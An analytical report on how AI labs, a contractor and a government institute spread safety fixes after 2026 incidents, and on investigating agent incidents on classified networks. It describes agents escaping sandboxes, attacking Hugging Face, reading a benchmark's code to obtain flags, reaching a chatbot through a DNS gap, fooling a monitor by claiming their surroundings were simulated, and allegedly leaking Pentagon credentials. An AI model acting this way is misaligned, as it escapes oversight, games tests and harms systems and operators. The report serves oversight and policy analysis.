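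Suppose laboratory A reports in July that its agents misbehaved when their test tasks were impossible, and in August laboratory B starts checking that its own tasks can be solved. B may have read A's report and copied the remedy. But if both buy tests from the same contractor, the contractor may have added the check for all its customers. B may also have found broken tasks of its own in the spring and been working on the check since then. Or a senator may have written to both companies, and each wanted to show that it had acted by the end of the summer.

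Dates can rule out some of these histories. If B's engineers designed the check in May, A's report can't have given them the idea, though it may have helped them get the staff to finish it. If the contractor changed its tests before either laboratory announced anything, B's announcement may only describe what it had bought. Dates are much less useful for confirming a history, especially for the summer of 2026, when disclosures, political letters and new discoveries often came within days of one another.

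Documents can provide stronger evidence. The best would be an internal record from the time of the decision that names A's incident as the reason. A public post giving the same reason is useful but weaker, since companies write such posts afterwards and for an audience. It also helps if B's fix contains a detail that B could only have learned from A. A contractor's notices to its customers would show who changed what. Comparing a company's measures with its critics' demands can reveal the influence of public pressure, because a company that mainly wants to satisfy critics will tend to choose measures they can see.

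Several of these explanations can apply to the same fix. For example, a laboratory may have planned a change for months and then made it quickly because a competitor's incident frightened its managers.

### The searches of old transcripts

Anthropic's search meets most of these tests. It began right after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic named that statement as the reason, and the first letter from Congress discussed below came more than two weeks later. News coverage may have added some pressure, but it was about the same disclosure.

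OpenAI's disclosure led within eight days, through a competitor and a shared contractor, to the discovery of another incident involving OpenAI's own models. By July 24 Anthropic had found three incidents in exercises built by the contractor, Irregular. Irregular worked on the problem with one of its customers, apparently Anthropic, then disabled the exercise and reviewed its logs. On July 29 it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also been involved in an incident.

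AISI discovered the incident independently, through its own security monitoring. That discovery led it to audit old tests, and AISI gives no other reason for the audit. The audit and Anthropic's search both came within about two weeks of OpenAI's statement, so they would seem to have the same cause if one looked only at the dates.

### Isolation and monitoring

Anthropic learned from its own incidents that it had relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI believed was sealed, and Anthropic writes that this showed it should also harden the sandbox itself. It could hardly have learned that from its own incidents, because the internet connection was already open in them. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and set unreleased models to look for ways out.

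This is good evidence that the fix spread, but the change built on earlier work. In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. It had also been using its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have led Anthropic to extend the work to them.

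OpenAI's reasons for its fixes are less clear. On August 18 it announced new safeguards and a two-week pause in some training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the attack had underscored their urgency. OpenAI had also concluded that its unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy committed it to pausing development. OpenAI's post on the pause gives both reasons. On August 26, OpenAI described its stronger safeguards as a response to the attack and, separately, to Astra's capabilities.

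These statements are compatible, but they show how hard it is to attribute a fix to one cause, even within a single company. The policy commitment is a plausible cause of the pause, but the attack is a more likely cause of the new monitoring rules, because OpenAI's monitors had not been running on the tests from which the agents escaped. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For models in Astra's class, the rule also covers all other tool use.

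OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be too favourable, since OpenAI used lessons from the attack to make its monitoring better at recognising that kind of behaviour. Anthropic built a live monitor that stops a run when a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It reports that this monitor reliably catches the behaviour in its incidents, but this may also be too favourable, since those incidents prompted it to build the monitor.

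Anthropic also tested an older monitor that it had designed mainly to catch sabotage. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because it treated the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated as true. When Anthropic withheld the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. This finding would be useful to any laboratory that relies on reading its models' reasoning, as OpenAI does. If OpenAI reported testing its own monitors for the same weakness because of Anthropic's result, that would be a clear case of a lesson spreading from Anthropic to OpenAI.

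### Requirements on outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally. Under these practices, a test should by default have no internet access beyond the connection to the model. Testers should verify this before every evaluation, let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor each run as it happens.

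One of the practices comes directly from the Irregular exercises. Testers should write a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". In the exercises the claim was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat the real internet as a simulation. An instruction would still have been correct despite the misconfiguration.

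Other items closely resemble what AISI had announced 27 days earlier. AISI said it would justify internet access case by case, build live monitoring, and check that tasks were solvable by the intended route. Anthropic may have taken these ideas from AISI, or both may have drawn the obvious conclusions from an incident they were investigating together. Their published posts don't show which explanation is right, though drafts or emails from early August probably would.

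Anthropic could spread these practices quickly because testers need its permission to use the models. Some testers also work for other laboratories, so the practices may protect those laboratories as well. If Irregular hardens an environment to satisfy Anthropic, it will presumably use the same environment for OpenAI. An outsider who saw OpenAI's tests improve might then conclude that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic, when the improvement came from a

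 supplier they share.

Irregular's most certain contribution was to withdraw the flawed exercise and add safeguards to the environment, which removed the same danger for all its customers. It also intends to recheck invented company names before each run, because someone may register a matching web address after the first check. It has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment and is expanding human review of what models do.

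On August 4 OpenAI promised that within weeks it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and how testers should report incidents. It also promised to bring together other laboratories, evaluators and government institutes. This was only an announcement, but if OpenAI publishes its own requirements, their wording may show how much it took from Anthropic's.

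### Broken and impossible tasks

OpenAI's investigation strengthened the case that impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Among ExploitGym's 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the attack. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

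This difference is large enough to make checking tasks worthwhile, and several organisations have decided to do so. The difference doesn't prove that the tasks were impossible, or that impossibility caused the misconduct. Agents that solved their tasks quickly had less time to find the board and less need for help.

Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI have chosen different remedies. Anthropic's rules for testers and AISI's planned checks are meant to keep impossible tasks out of tests. OpenAI is expanding its use of training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping. The two approaches work best together. Removing impossible tasks makes a test safer to run, but users will sometimes give a model an impossible task by accident, so the model still has to learn how to respond.

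Anthropic had been working on both remedies before the summer, so these efforts cannot be the result of OpenAI's July disclosure. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repair. It had also prepared environments that reward a model for accepting failure, but did not use them to train the released Mythos 5. The work was imperfect, though, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments.

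OpenAI also had earlier experience to draw on. In a post on models that work for long periods, it described a model that often kept looking for ways around its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI presented such observations as a way to improve evaluations and safeguards. Lessons should spread more easily within a company than between companies, because there are no trade secrets to protect, yet OpenAI's safeguards did not cover the ExploitGym runs in July.

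The strongest evidence that any of these fixes changes behaviour comes from Anthropic's experiment with additional alignment training, which reduced biased reasoning in a copy of Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also score much better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, averaging about 1.7 and 1.6 compared with 4.1 (lower is better). Anthropic attributes those two models' better scores to training changes it had made for other reasons, and says it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analysed the incidents.

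OpenAI reports a larger effect from protections it already had. In a test it created after the attack, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI doesn't say how often the fall was that large. It had not been applying these protections to its ExploitGym tests, and it doesn't say that it does now.

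### Tests and transcripts that others can use

Anthropic has made three scenarios based on the summer's incidents a standard part of its pre-release testing. One combines its own incidents with AISI's, and another is a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic could not have built the copy without OpenAI's description of the attack, and it thanked OpenAI for sharing the details, so the origin of this test is unusually clear.

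The scenario's value as protection is less certain. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, so Anthropic cannot yet use the scenario to tell whether one released model is safer than another, but it can use it to detect whether a later model gets worse. A laboratory that tests only for last summer's incidents will miss new ones, and Anthropic admits that its earlier tests did not anticipate last summer's. It is now adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of steps and situations with several agents.

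Other laboratories could use the PyPI transcript that Anthropic published to start their own models from the point at which Mythos 5 chose to publish a malicious package, and see how many continue. The comparison would be imperfect, because each model would inherit decisions that Claude had made, but the test would need few resources and every laboratory would start from the same evidence. If another laboratory described such a test in a system card, outsiders could see that the transcript had been reused.

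### How strong the evidence is

The table below grades each mitigation by the strongest evidence for it. "Announced" means an organisation has said it will make a change, and "put in place" means it says it has done so. The stronger grades are "checked by an outsider" and "shown to reduce the behaviour". A company can earn the last grade through its own experiments, without an outside check.

| Mitigation | Origin | Adopter | Date in 2026 | Strength of evidence |
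|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of old transcripts | OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | From July 23 | Put in place |
| Search of old transcripts | Its own incident | AISI | August | Put in place |
| Withdrawal of the flawed exercise, with added safeguards | Work with a customer, apparently Anthropic | Irregular, for all its customers | By July 30 | Put in place |
| Stronger sandboxes for hacking tests | OpenAI's disclosure, on top of earlier work | Anthropic | By August 31 | Put in place |
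| Isolation of training and test networks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's capabilities | OpenAI | August, with additions after September 20 | Put in place for some work |
| Wider monitoring of training and tests | Hugging Face attack and Astra's capabilities | OpenAI | By August 26 | Put in place |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Its own incidents | Anthropic | By August 31 | Put in place |
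| Limits on internet access and live monitoring | Its own incident | AISI | August 4 | Announced |
| Practices for outside testers, including checks that tasks are solvable | Irregular's and AISI's incidents | Anthropic's testers | By August 31 | Put in place |
| Repair of broken training tasks | Problems found before the incidents | Anthropic | April | Put in place |
| Training to accept failure on impossible tasks | Work begun before the incidents | Anthropic | Expanded after Mythos 5 | Shown to reduce biased reasoning, in Anthropic's own tests |
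| Training to stop safely on broken tasks | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | August | Put in place in part |
| Tests modelled on incidents | Its own, AISI's and OpenAI's incidents | Anthropic | By September 9 | Put in place |
| Replays of the PyPI transcript | Anthropic's publication | None identified | Possible since September 9 | No evidence of adoption |
| Rules for disclosing misbehaviour | Probably public criticism | OpenAI and Anthropic | September 5 and 9 | Announced |

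No entry in the table is based on a published outside check. METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring covered the system before the August changes and did not verify the repairs.

Anthropic is the only laboratory that the table shows learning from a competitor. This may be because Anthropic explains its reasons in more detail than others do. OpenAI's engineers, for example, may have copied half of Anthropic's list of practices without anybody writing a post about it.

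The last row is the most likely case of two companies responding to the same public pressure. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings on the German wiki, which they had reconstructed from its edit history. The next day, as SiliconANGLE reported, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. On September 9, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process, with clear criteria, for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour. Neither company said it was responding to the other.

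Politicians were asking for information at the same time. Representative Casar led a first demand to OpenAI on August 10 and followed it with another letter after OpenAI's August reports. On September 9 Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about the use of public websites and reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. These critics wanted better disclosure, so pressure plausibly explains why disclosure improved. Pressure explains the repair of training tasks much less well, since few people outside Anthropic could have known that the tasks needed repair.

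### What intermediaries have passed on

An intermediary can tell several organisations about a problem that only one of them has found. Irregular did this most directly when it warned OpenAI. It also withdrew the exercise, so no customer had to make that fix itself. It has promised a white paper on running hacking tests safely, and OpenAI intends to contribute. But Irregular delayed its public account until the affected customers had commented. A contractor owes its customers confidentiality, so organisations that aren't customers may be the last to learn about a problem.

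AISI passed on descriptions of what the agents had done. It told OpenAI on August 3, six days after discovering the incident and a day before publishing. Anthropic later turned the incident into a test. Government institutes had also helped with fixes before that summer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits testing by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, with materially improving the security of the company's systems, and encourages other developers to share their lessons more widely.

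AISI's guidelines already recommended fitting a sandbox to the design of each test, but they weren't applied to the test that went wrong. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Other organisations therefore can't assume that every team will follow guidance just because the organisation has adopted it.

The AI Evaluator Forum has mainly shared terms of access. Its standard terms and its September letter cover independence, publication and contact with staff. Both could help outsiders check fixes, but neither contains instructions for isolating a network.

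The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, is better placed to circulate technical warnings, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. These exchanges are largely private, so the fact that the companies' public accounts don't mention the forum is not evidence that it did nothing. To show the forum's influence, a member would have to say that a particular warning came through it and what the member changed as a result.

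### Why some fixes travel more easily than others

A laboratory can advise others to block internet access without revealing how it trains its models. It is harder to share the training tasks that teach a model to stop, or the programs that score them, because competitors could use these to improve their own products. Anthropic has published the idea behind its impossible tasks and some results, but not the tasks themselves. The published material may be enough for another laboratory to build its own version.

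Trade secrets therefore favour the spread of containment over the spread of better training, but containment may lose its value sooner. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants authorities to enforce minimum standards uniformly, so that models no longer have a motive to cheat. Closing open connections is still worthwhile however the models are trained, because an open connection was enough to cause the Irregular incidents.

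Liability also discourages sharing because a company that publishes a fix reveals that it previously lacked one. California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own reports. A published practice can also affect competitors. If Anthropic tells testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, a court may later ask why another laboratory did not. That risk encourages the other laboratory to adopt the practice, but also encourages the whole industry to keep its standards vague.

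Under competition law, warning a competitor about a flaw in shared software carries much less risk than joint action. An agreement among rivals to delay their models could look like an agreement to restrict supply, and a joint decision to stop using a contractor could look like a boycott. Anthropic appears to have this problem in mind when it calls for a "lawful" way for companies to coordinate the pace of development, which it says requires coordination between government and industry. Company lawyers who are unsure about the law may still be cautious about exchanges that it would allow.

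Details of a fix can help attackers. For ordinary software flaws, the established remedy is to tell the product's maker privately. OpenAI did this when it reported a vulnerability to JFrog, the maker of its software server, and JFrog could then repair the product for its other customers. But when models from several laboratories have learned the same habit, no single company can repair it for all of them, so a warning has to reach each laboratory separately.

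Agents can read published details too. In July some of OpenAI's agents read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, and used them to work out the flags without solving the tasks. A laboratory that publishes a test for others to use may have to assume that future models will know about it. Irregular suggests agreeing in advance on a framework for sharing sensitive evidence such as transcripts. This would let laboratories exchange details privately within days of an incident, instead of waiting for lawyers to negotiate terms.

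### Did OpenAI's fixes hold?

On September 20, less than a month after OpenAI described its new safeguards, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* recounts the events from OpenAI's report. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed which benchmark the task came from and looked for the answer in the benchmark's data. It then tested its network access and found that the system for looking up web addresses could still reach the public internet. It used this gap to send questions to an outside chatbot, including 18 after confirming that the route worked.

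Some of the August measures worked. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring detected the access after about 15 minutes, and a human began reviewing it three minutes later. In the spring and early summer, agents had used their message boards for weeks before incident responders understood what the boards were.

OpenAI's isolation of the model and its response both failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown did not work, which left staff unsure whether to stop the run. The run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had said in August that responders should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert in the most severe category was false. It is unclear whether this alert was in that category. If it was,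 staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed; otherwise, OpenAI's system had underrated an agent's escape to the internet.

OpenAI permanently stopped the run and paused other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It added blocking controls at two independent layers and says either would have prevented the access. It also found other cases of agents reaching outside services by similar routes. Monitoring had rated some of these as less severe than OpenAI expected, and some reviewers had taken an agent's failure to get useful information as a sign that it had not gained outside access.

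OpenAI's argument that the training was safe assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and this single escape disproves that assumption. The incident also shows the limits of copying rules. OpenAI already intended this agent to have no live internet access, much as Anthropic's practices recommend, but it lacked an effective check that the rule held for every route out.

One more incident can't show whether the August fixes reduced misbehaviour. Suppose agents escaped 40 times in a million runs before the fixes, and monitors noticed 10 of the escapes. If the fixes halved escapes to 20 in another million runs and better monitors noticed 18 of them, OpenAI would record nearly twice as many escapes even though the real number had fallen by half. An outsider who saw only the recorded incidents would wrongly conclude that misbehaviour had increased.

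Late discoveries also make it harder to tell whether a fix worked. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported on more than ten previously undisclosed websites that agents had used for unauthorised communication earlier in the year. Mediafax reported that an agent accessed an Australian government health portal without authorisation on June 18, and that OpenAI did not identify this until August 11. Both incidents became public in September, but neither is evidence that a fix adopted in August failed.

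The September agent was still in training, and OpenAI says its reward system already correctly penalised this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model often has to try something before a penalty can teach it to stop, so an attempt during training is weaker evidence against the training method than the same attempt by a finished model. But an attempt that reaches a real network is just as dangerous during training, so isolation has to work even if the rewards are right.

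OpenAI could test whether the fixes are working by applying the same monitor to transcripts from before and after August, comparing only similar tasks and models, and publishing the number of attempts and escapes per run. It would have to count attempts and escapes separately, because better isolation could prevent escapes without making agents less likely to attempt them. OpenAI already has much of what it needs for this comparison, since it has used its newer monitors to trace how cheating and unauthorised communication rose during training that contributed to the model behind the July attack. METR could check part of the result under its November agreement to examine OpenAI's largest training run.

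## Incidents in classified settings

OpenAI could let METR examine its largest training run because the run took place on OpenAI's own systems. If one of its agents misbehaved on a classified military network, OpenAI could not let METR investigate, or even tell most of its own engineers what had happened, without the government's permission.

### Who may see classified information

US officials classify information when its release could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) according to how serious the damage would be. To see it, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background check if it decides it can trust them with information up to a certain level. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information.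 A METR researcher with a top-secret clearance could therefore read top-secret transcripts only if the officials in charge agreed that the researcher needed them.

The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese account of WIRED's reporting, repeats an example that Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave the magazine. The location of a dangerous material and the weak points of the facility that stores it may each be unclassified, but a thief who had both would know where to go and how to get in.

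An agent's transcript can easily become a collection of this kind. Suppose an agent on a military network looks up fuel prices, the depth of one harbour and the tides there for a week in March. Each fact is public, but together they suggest where and when ships will arrive. An investigator could remove every secret document from the transcript and it could still be classified. The investigator's report could have the same problem, because it brings together facts from many transcripts.

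### How each step changes

The table below compares the steps of an investigation in the unclassified cases of 2026 with the same steps on a classified system. The last column is mostly inferred from the rules on access.

| Step | Unclassified cases | Classified system |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the incident | Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it | Only cleared staff see the alerts, and one agency may be both the agent's operator and its victim |
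| Entering the site | OpenAI invited the investigators | An agency has to sponsor their clearances and approve the visit |
| Reading transcripts | GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 of them | Investigators work in a secure room and can use only AI models approved for that network |
| Re-running the model | Anthropic replayed its incidents from chosen points | Investigators need the same model on the classified network, or an unclassified copy of the situation |
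| Interviewing staff | Nine OpenAI researchers spoke in some depth | Staff can discuss only what the investigator is cleared for and needs to know; saying more may be a crime |
| Publishing | OpenAI redacted the report | The agency reviews the facts both separately and in combination |
| Warning other laboratories | Irregular told OpenAI | The recipient needs a clearance, a need to know and a secure way to receive the warning |

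Classification is probably the biggest obstacle at the first step, discovering that an incident happened. Outsiders helped uncover several of the 2026 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki posts, but a network cut off from the internet has no such witnesses. The isolation also protects outsiders from the agent, but an agent could still damage the network or mislead the people who rely on it.

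Re-running the model would also be difficult. Investigators could rebuild the situation on an ordinary computer with invented names and documents, but small details can change what a model does, as the banner did in Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7. If the copy left out a classified detail that had influenced the agent, the agent might behave well there and the investigators would draw the wrong conclusion.

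Reading the transcripts might be easier than it looks, because the Pentagon wants several companies' models on its classified networks. Investigators could have one company's model read the transcripts of another's agents, so they wouldn't have to rely on a model that took part in the incident.

Publication is less promising. 404 Media requested Air Force records about a test of generative AI and received whole pages of redactions (*Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*). METR can publicly question redactions at Anthropic, but an agency might not let an evaluator do the same, because the objection could confirm that a classified programme exists.

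Fixes may also be secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Hiding such measures from attackers makes sense, but laboratories outside the group could not adopt them.

### Which models are on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI technology on its classified networks. The official announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which handle highly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to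 deploy AI*, 2026). The announcement does not name the models or say which were already running.

Anthropic is missing from the list because it insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused these terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, a senior official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), said that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' and expected to finish that month. He also described military staff using OpenAI's and xAI's models on Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir.

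The official list may be incomplete. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, to help the agency use Claude Mythos for offensive hacking. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this. If the report is right, one of the models that caused the most concern in the summer's tests was also in use where outsiders are least able to examine it.

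It is also unclear how much these models can do on their own. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot there than a free-roaming agent and appeared only in tightly controlled places. A chatbot without tools can give bad advice, but it can't break out of a sandbox. The Pentagon says its staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, but one official told Vincent that he could not build agents on it. The Pentagon may be using the word "agent" loosely. We therefore can't infer much from its figure about how many agents on classified networks could cause an incident.

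### Monitoring and incident reports in the agreements

OpenAI writes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it deploys its models for the department only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards, and involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances in the work. These people might well notice an agent misbehaving. But OpenAI presents its classifiers, the programs that check how people use the models, as a way to enforce its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. All three concern what the government might do with a model, so an agent that stole an administrator's password to finish a routine database task would break none of them.

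The clauses that OpenAI quotes mention "well-established safety and oversight protocols", but not incident reports or who should receive them. The Pentagon's announcement of the eight agreements mentions neither monitoring nor incident reports. Other parts of the contracts may cover both. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. A February amendment to OpenAI's contract contains a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of that section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because the outlet was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

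Even a released document may not be the contract in force. One such document described models with "minimal refusal rates" for some military work. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, a Pentagon lawyer at first confirmed the document, but OpenAI and the Pentagon said it was an early draft and that the final contract had no such wording.

Members of Congress have also had trouble getting the terms. In a letter to the defense secretary on July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the agreements permit all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and, as far as practicable, unclassified answers to her questions. She asked about surveillance, weapons and the accuracy of the models, but not about how often an agent has exceeded its instructions or who would be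 told. Congress could ask for the number of such incidents without asking about any particular mission.

### What the reporting laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. If a European army's agent attacked the army's own network, the Act would not require a report. The position is less clear for a company that also sells the underlying model to the public, because the exemption refers to AI systems and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. If the same fault could affect civilian users, the Commission would have a reasonable argument for asking about it.

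California's law has no blanket exemption for national security. To protect national security, developers may redact the safety documents they have to publish, but they must describe the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A confidentiality clause in such a contract might therefore override the duty to report an incident, and outsiders could not tell because they cannot read the contract. Neither California nor New York could make a company hand over classified information, since federal law forbids unauthorised disclosure and takes precedence over state law.

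Federal contractors have their own reporting duties, but they report to the government, not the public. A disputed case from 2026 shows that outsiders may learn little even when the network is unclassified.

### The Claude agent on a Pentagon network

On October 29, 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system used by several intelligence agencies. The magazine's unnamed sources said the agent ran there for two months earlier in the year before anyone noticed. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, the contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. The credentials gave it administrator access and let it bypass the security checks in the normal login process.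 The agent then appears to have sent the credentials, some passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

The network, NIPRNet, is unclassified and connected to the internet. The system held controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive enough that the government restricts who handles it. WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system.

Accenture says the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it met its legal and contractual obligations. When WIRED pressed the company, it did not say who had investigated. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks.

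IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* points out that Accenture did not say whether it was denying the connection and the data transfer themselves. The denial might mean that no agent was ever connected, or that one was connected but the company broke no rule. Calling the investigation independent doesn't help much when nobody outside knows who carried it out, who paid for it or which logs the investigators saw. OpenAI put many limits on METR and Redwood's inquiry, but readers could see what those limits were.

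The Pentagon's silence isn't evidence either way, since it would presumably respond the same way if the story were false. The many news articles about the case repeat WIRED's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. Some also state its claims more strongly. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the leak of credentials as confirmed, while other accounts keep WIRED's more cautious wording.

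Outsiders can therefore conclude that people who claim knowledge of the case made specific and serious allegations, and that Accenture rejects them. They can't tell whether the agent leaked anything, or whether Accenture should have reported the matter to the government. WIRED's sources say it should have done so within 72 hours and at first did not. A federal contracting rule sets that deadline, but only for certain contractors and incidents, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established whether it applied.

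If the events did happen, the agent's share of the responsibility is also uncertain. According to 凤凰网, the data went out while the agent was connecting to an external tool. The contractor may have told it to use that tool, or it may have chosen the tool itself. Investigators could probably tell which from the transcript. The contractor allegedly used a personal account over the internet, so Anthropic may once have had part of the record on its own servers, which it would not have had if the model had run on an isolated classified network. Investigators could also use network logs to find out what data left, and the date the credentials were replaced to work out when someone recognised the problem.

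The experts WIRED consulted also worried about classified systems, because developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to isolated networks that hold secret and top-secret information. Williams warned that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then maliciously on a classified network. He doubted that automated checks, which look for common flaws, would always recognise a deliberately planted back door. WIRED did not report that this had happened. But if suspect code had moved to a classified network, an investigation that began with unclassified records would have to continue with records that only people with clearance could see. Williams's point about combined facts also means that a full public account of an unclassified breach might contain enough detail to be classified.

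Matt Triner, who founded the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that an incident like this one would need to be reported, but that contractors can fear losing work if they disclose a breach. The Pentagon also bars its staff from using Claude, so a contractor who reported the agent's behaviour would have had to admit to using Claude.

### Who could investigate

All the outside inquiries into the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute concern unclassified systems. The nearest example from a classified setting is a series of tests by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. From April 2024, its experts tried to get Claude to reveal dangerous nuclear information in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Specialists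 can therefore test a commercial model in a classified setting. But the tests are not a precedent for an outside evaluator reconstructing an incident, because the NNSA is a government agency and was looking for possible misuse.

An agency could sponsor clearances for some of METR's or Apollo's staff. This would be slow, and it would shrink an already small pool of candidates because US clearances generally go only to citizens. Cleared researchers would also have to submit their reports for government review, so they would lose much of the freedom to publish that evaluators have been asking laboratories for.

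Solving the shortage by choosing people mainly because they already have clearances would be a mistake. Microsoft used cleared US citizens to supervise engineers in China who helped maintain Pentagon computer systems. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* found that these supervisors often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing. One supervisor said that they were trusting the work not to be malicious but "really can't tell". A cleared official who had never studied an agent's transcripts would have much the same difficulty judging what the agent had done.

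Government institutes have more of the necessary skill. CAISI, the American counterpart of the UK institute, already tests models and could send a team to another agency. That team would still belong to the government it was examining, which proved awkward in the UK institute's own incident. The Pentagon also has an office for testing weapons and other systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, objected in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the Pentagon had halved this office while adopting AI faster.

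Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside US agencies, have legal powers that neither METR nor CAISI has. The Pentagon's inspector general has a right to the department's records and doesn't need an invitation from the office under investigation. The defense secretary can block inquiries into certain intelligence and operational matters, but Congress is then notified. The president can also dismiss an inspector general. Even so, an inspector general's investigation is probably the best existing way to learn what officials knew and who decided to let an agent continue. The inspector general could bring in evaluators with security clearances to help with questions about the model. The office could also examine the allegations against Accenture, since its remit includes the department's contractors.

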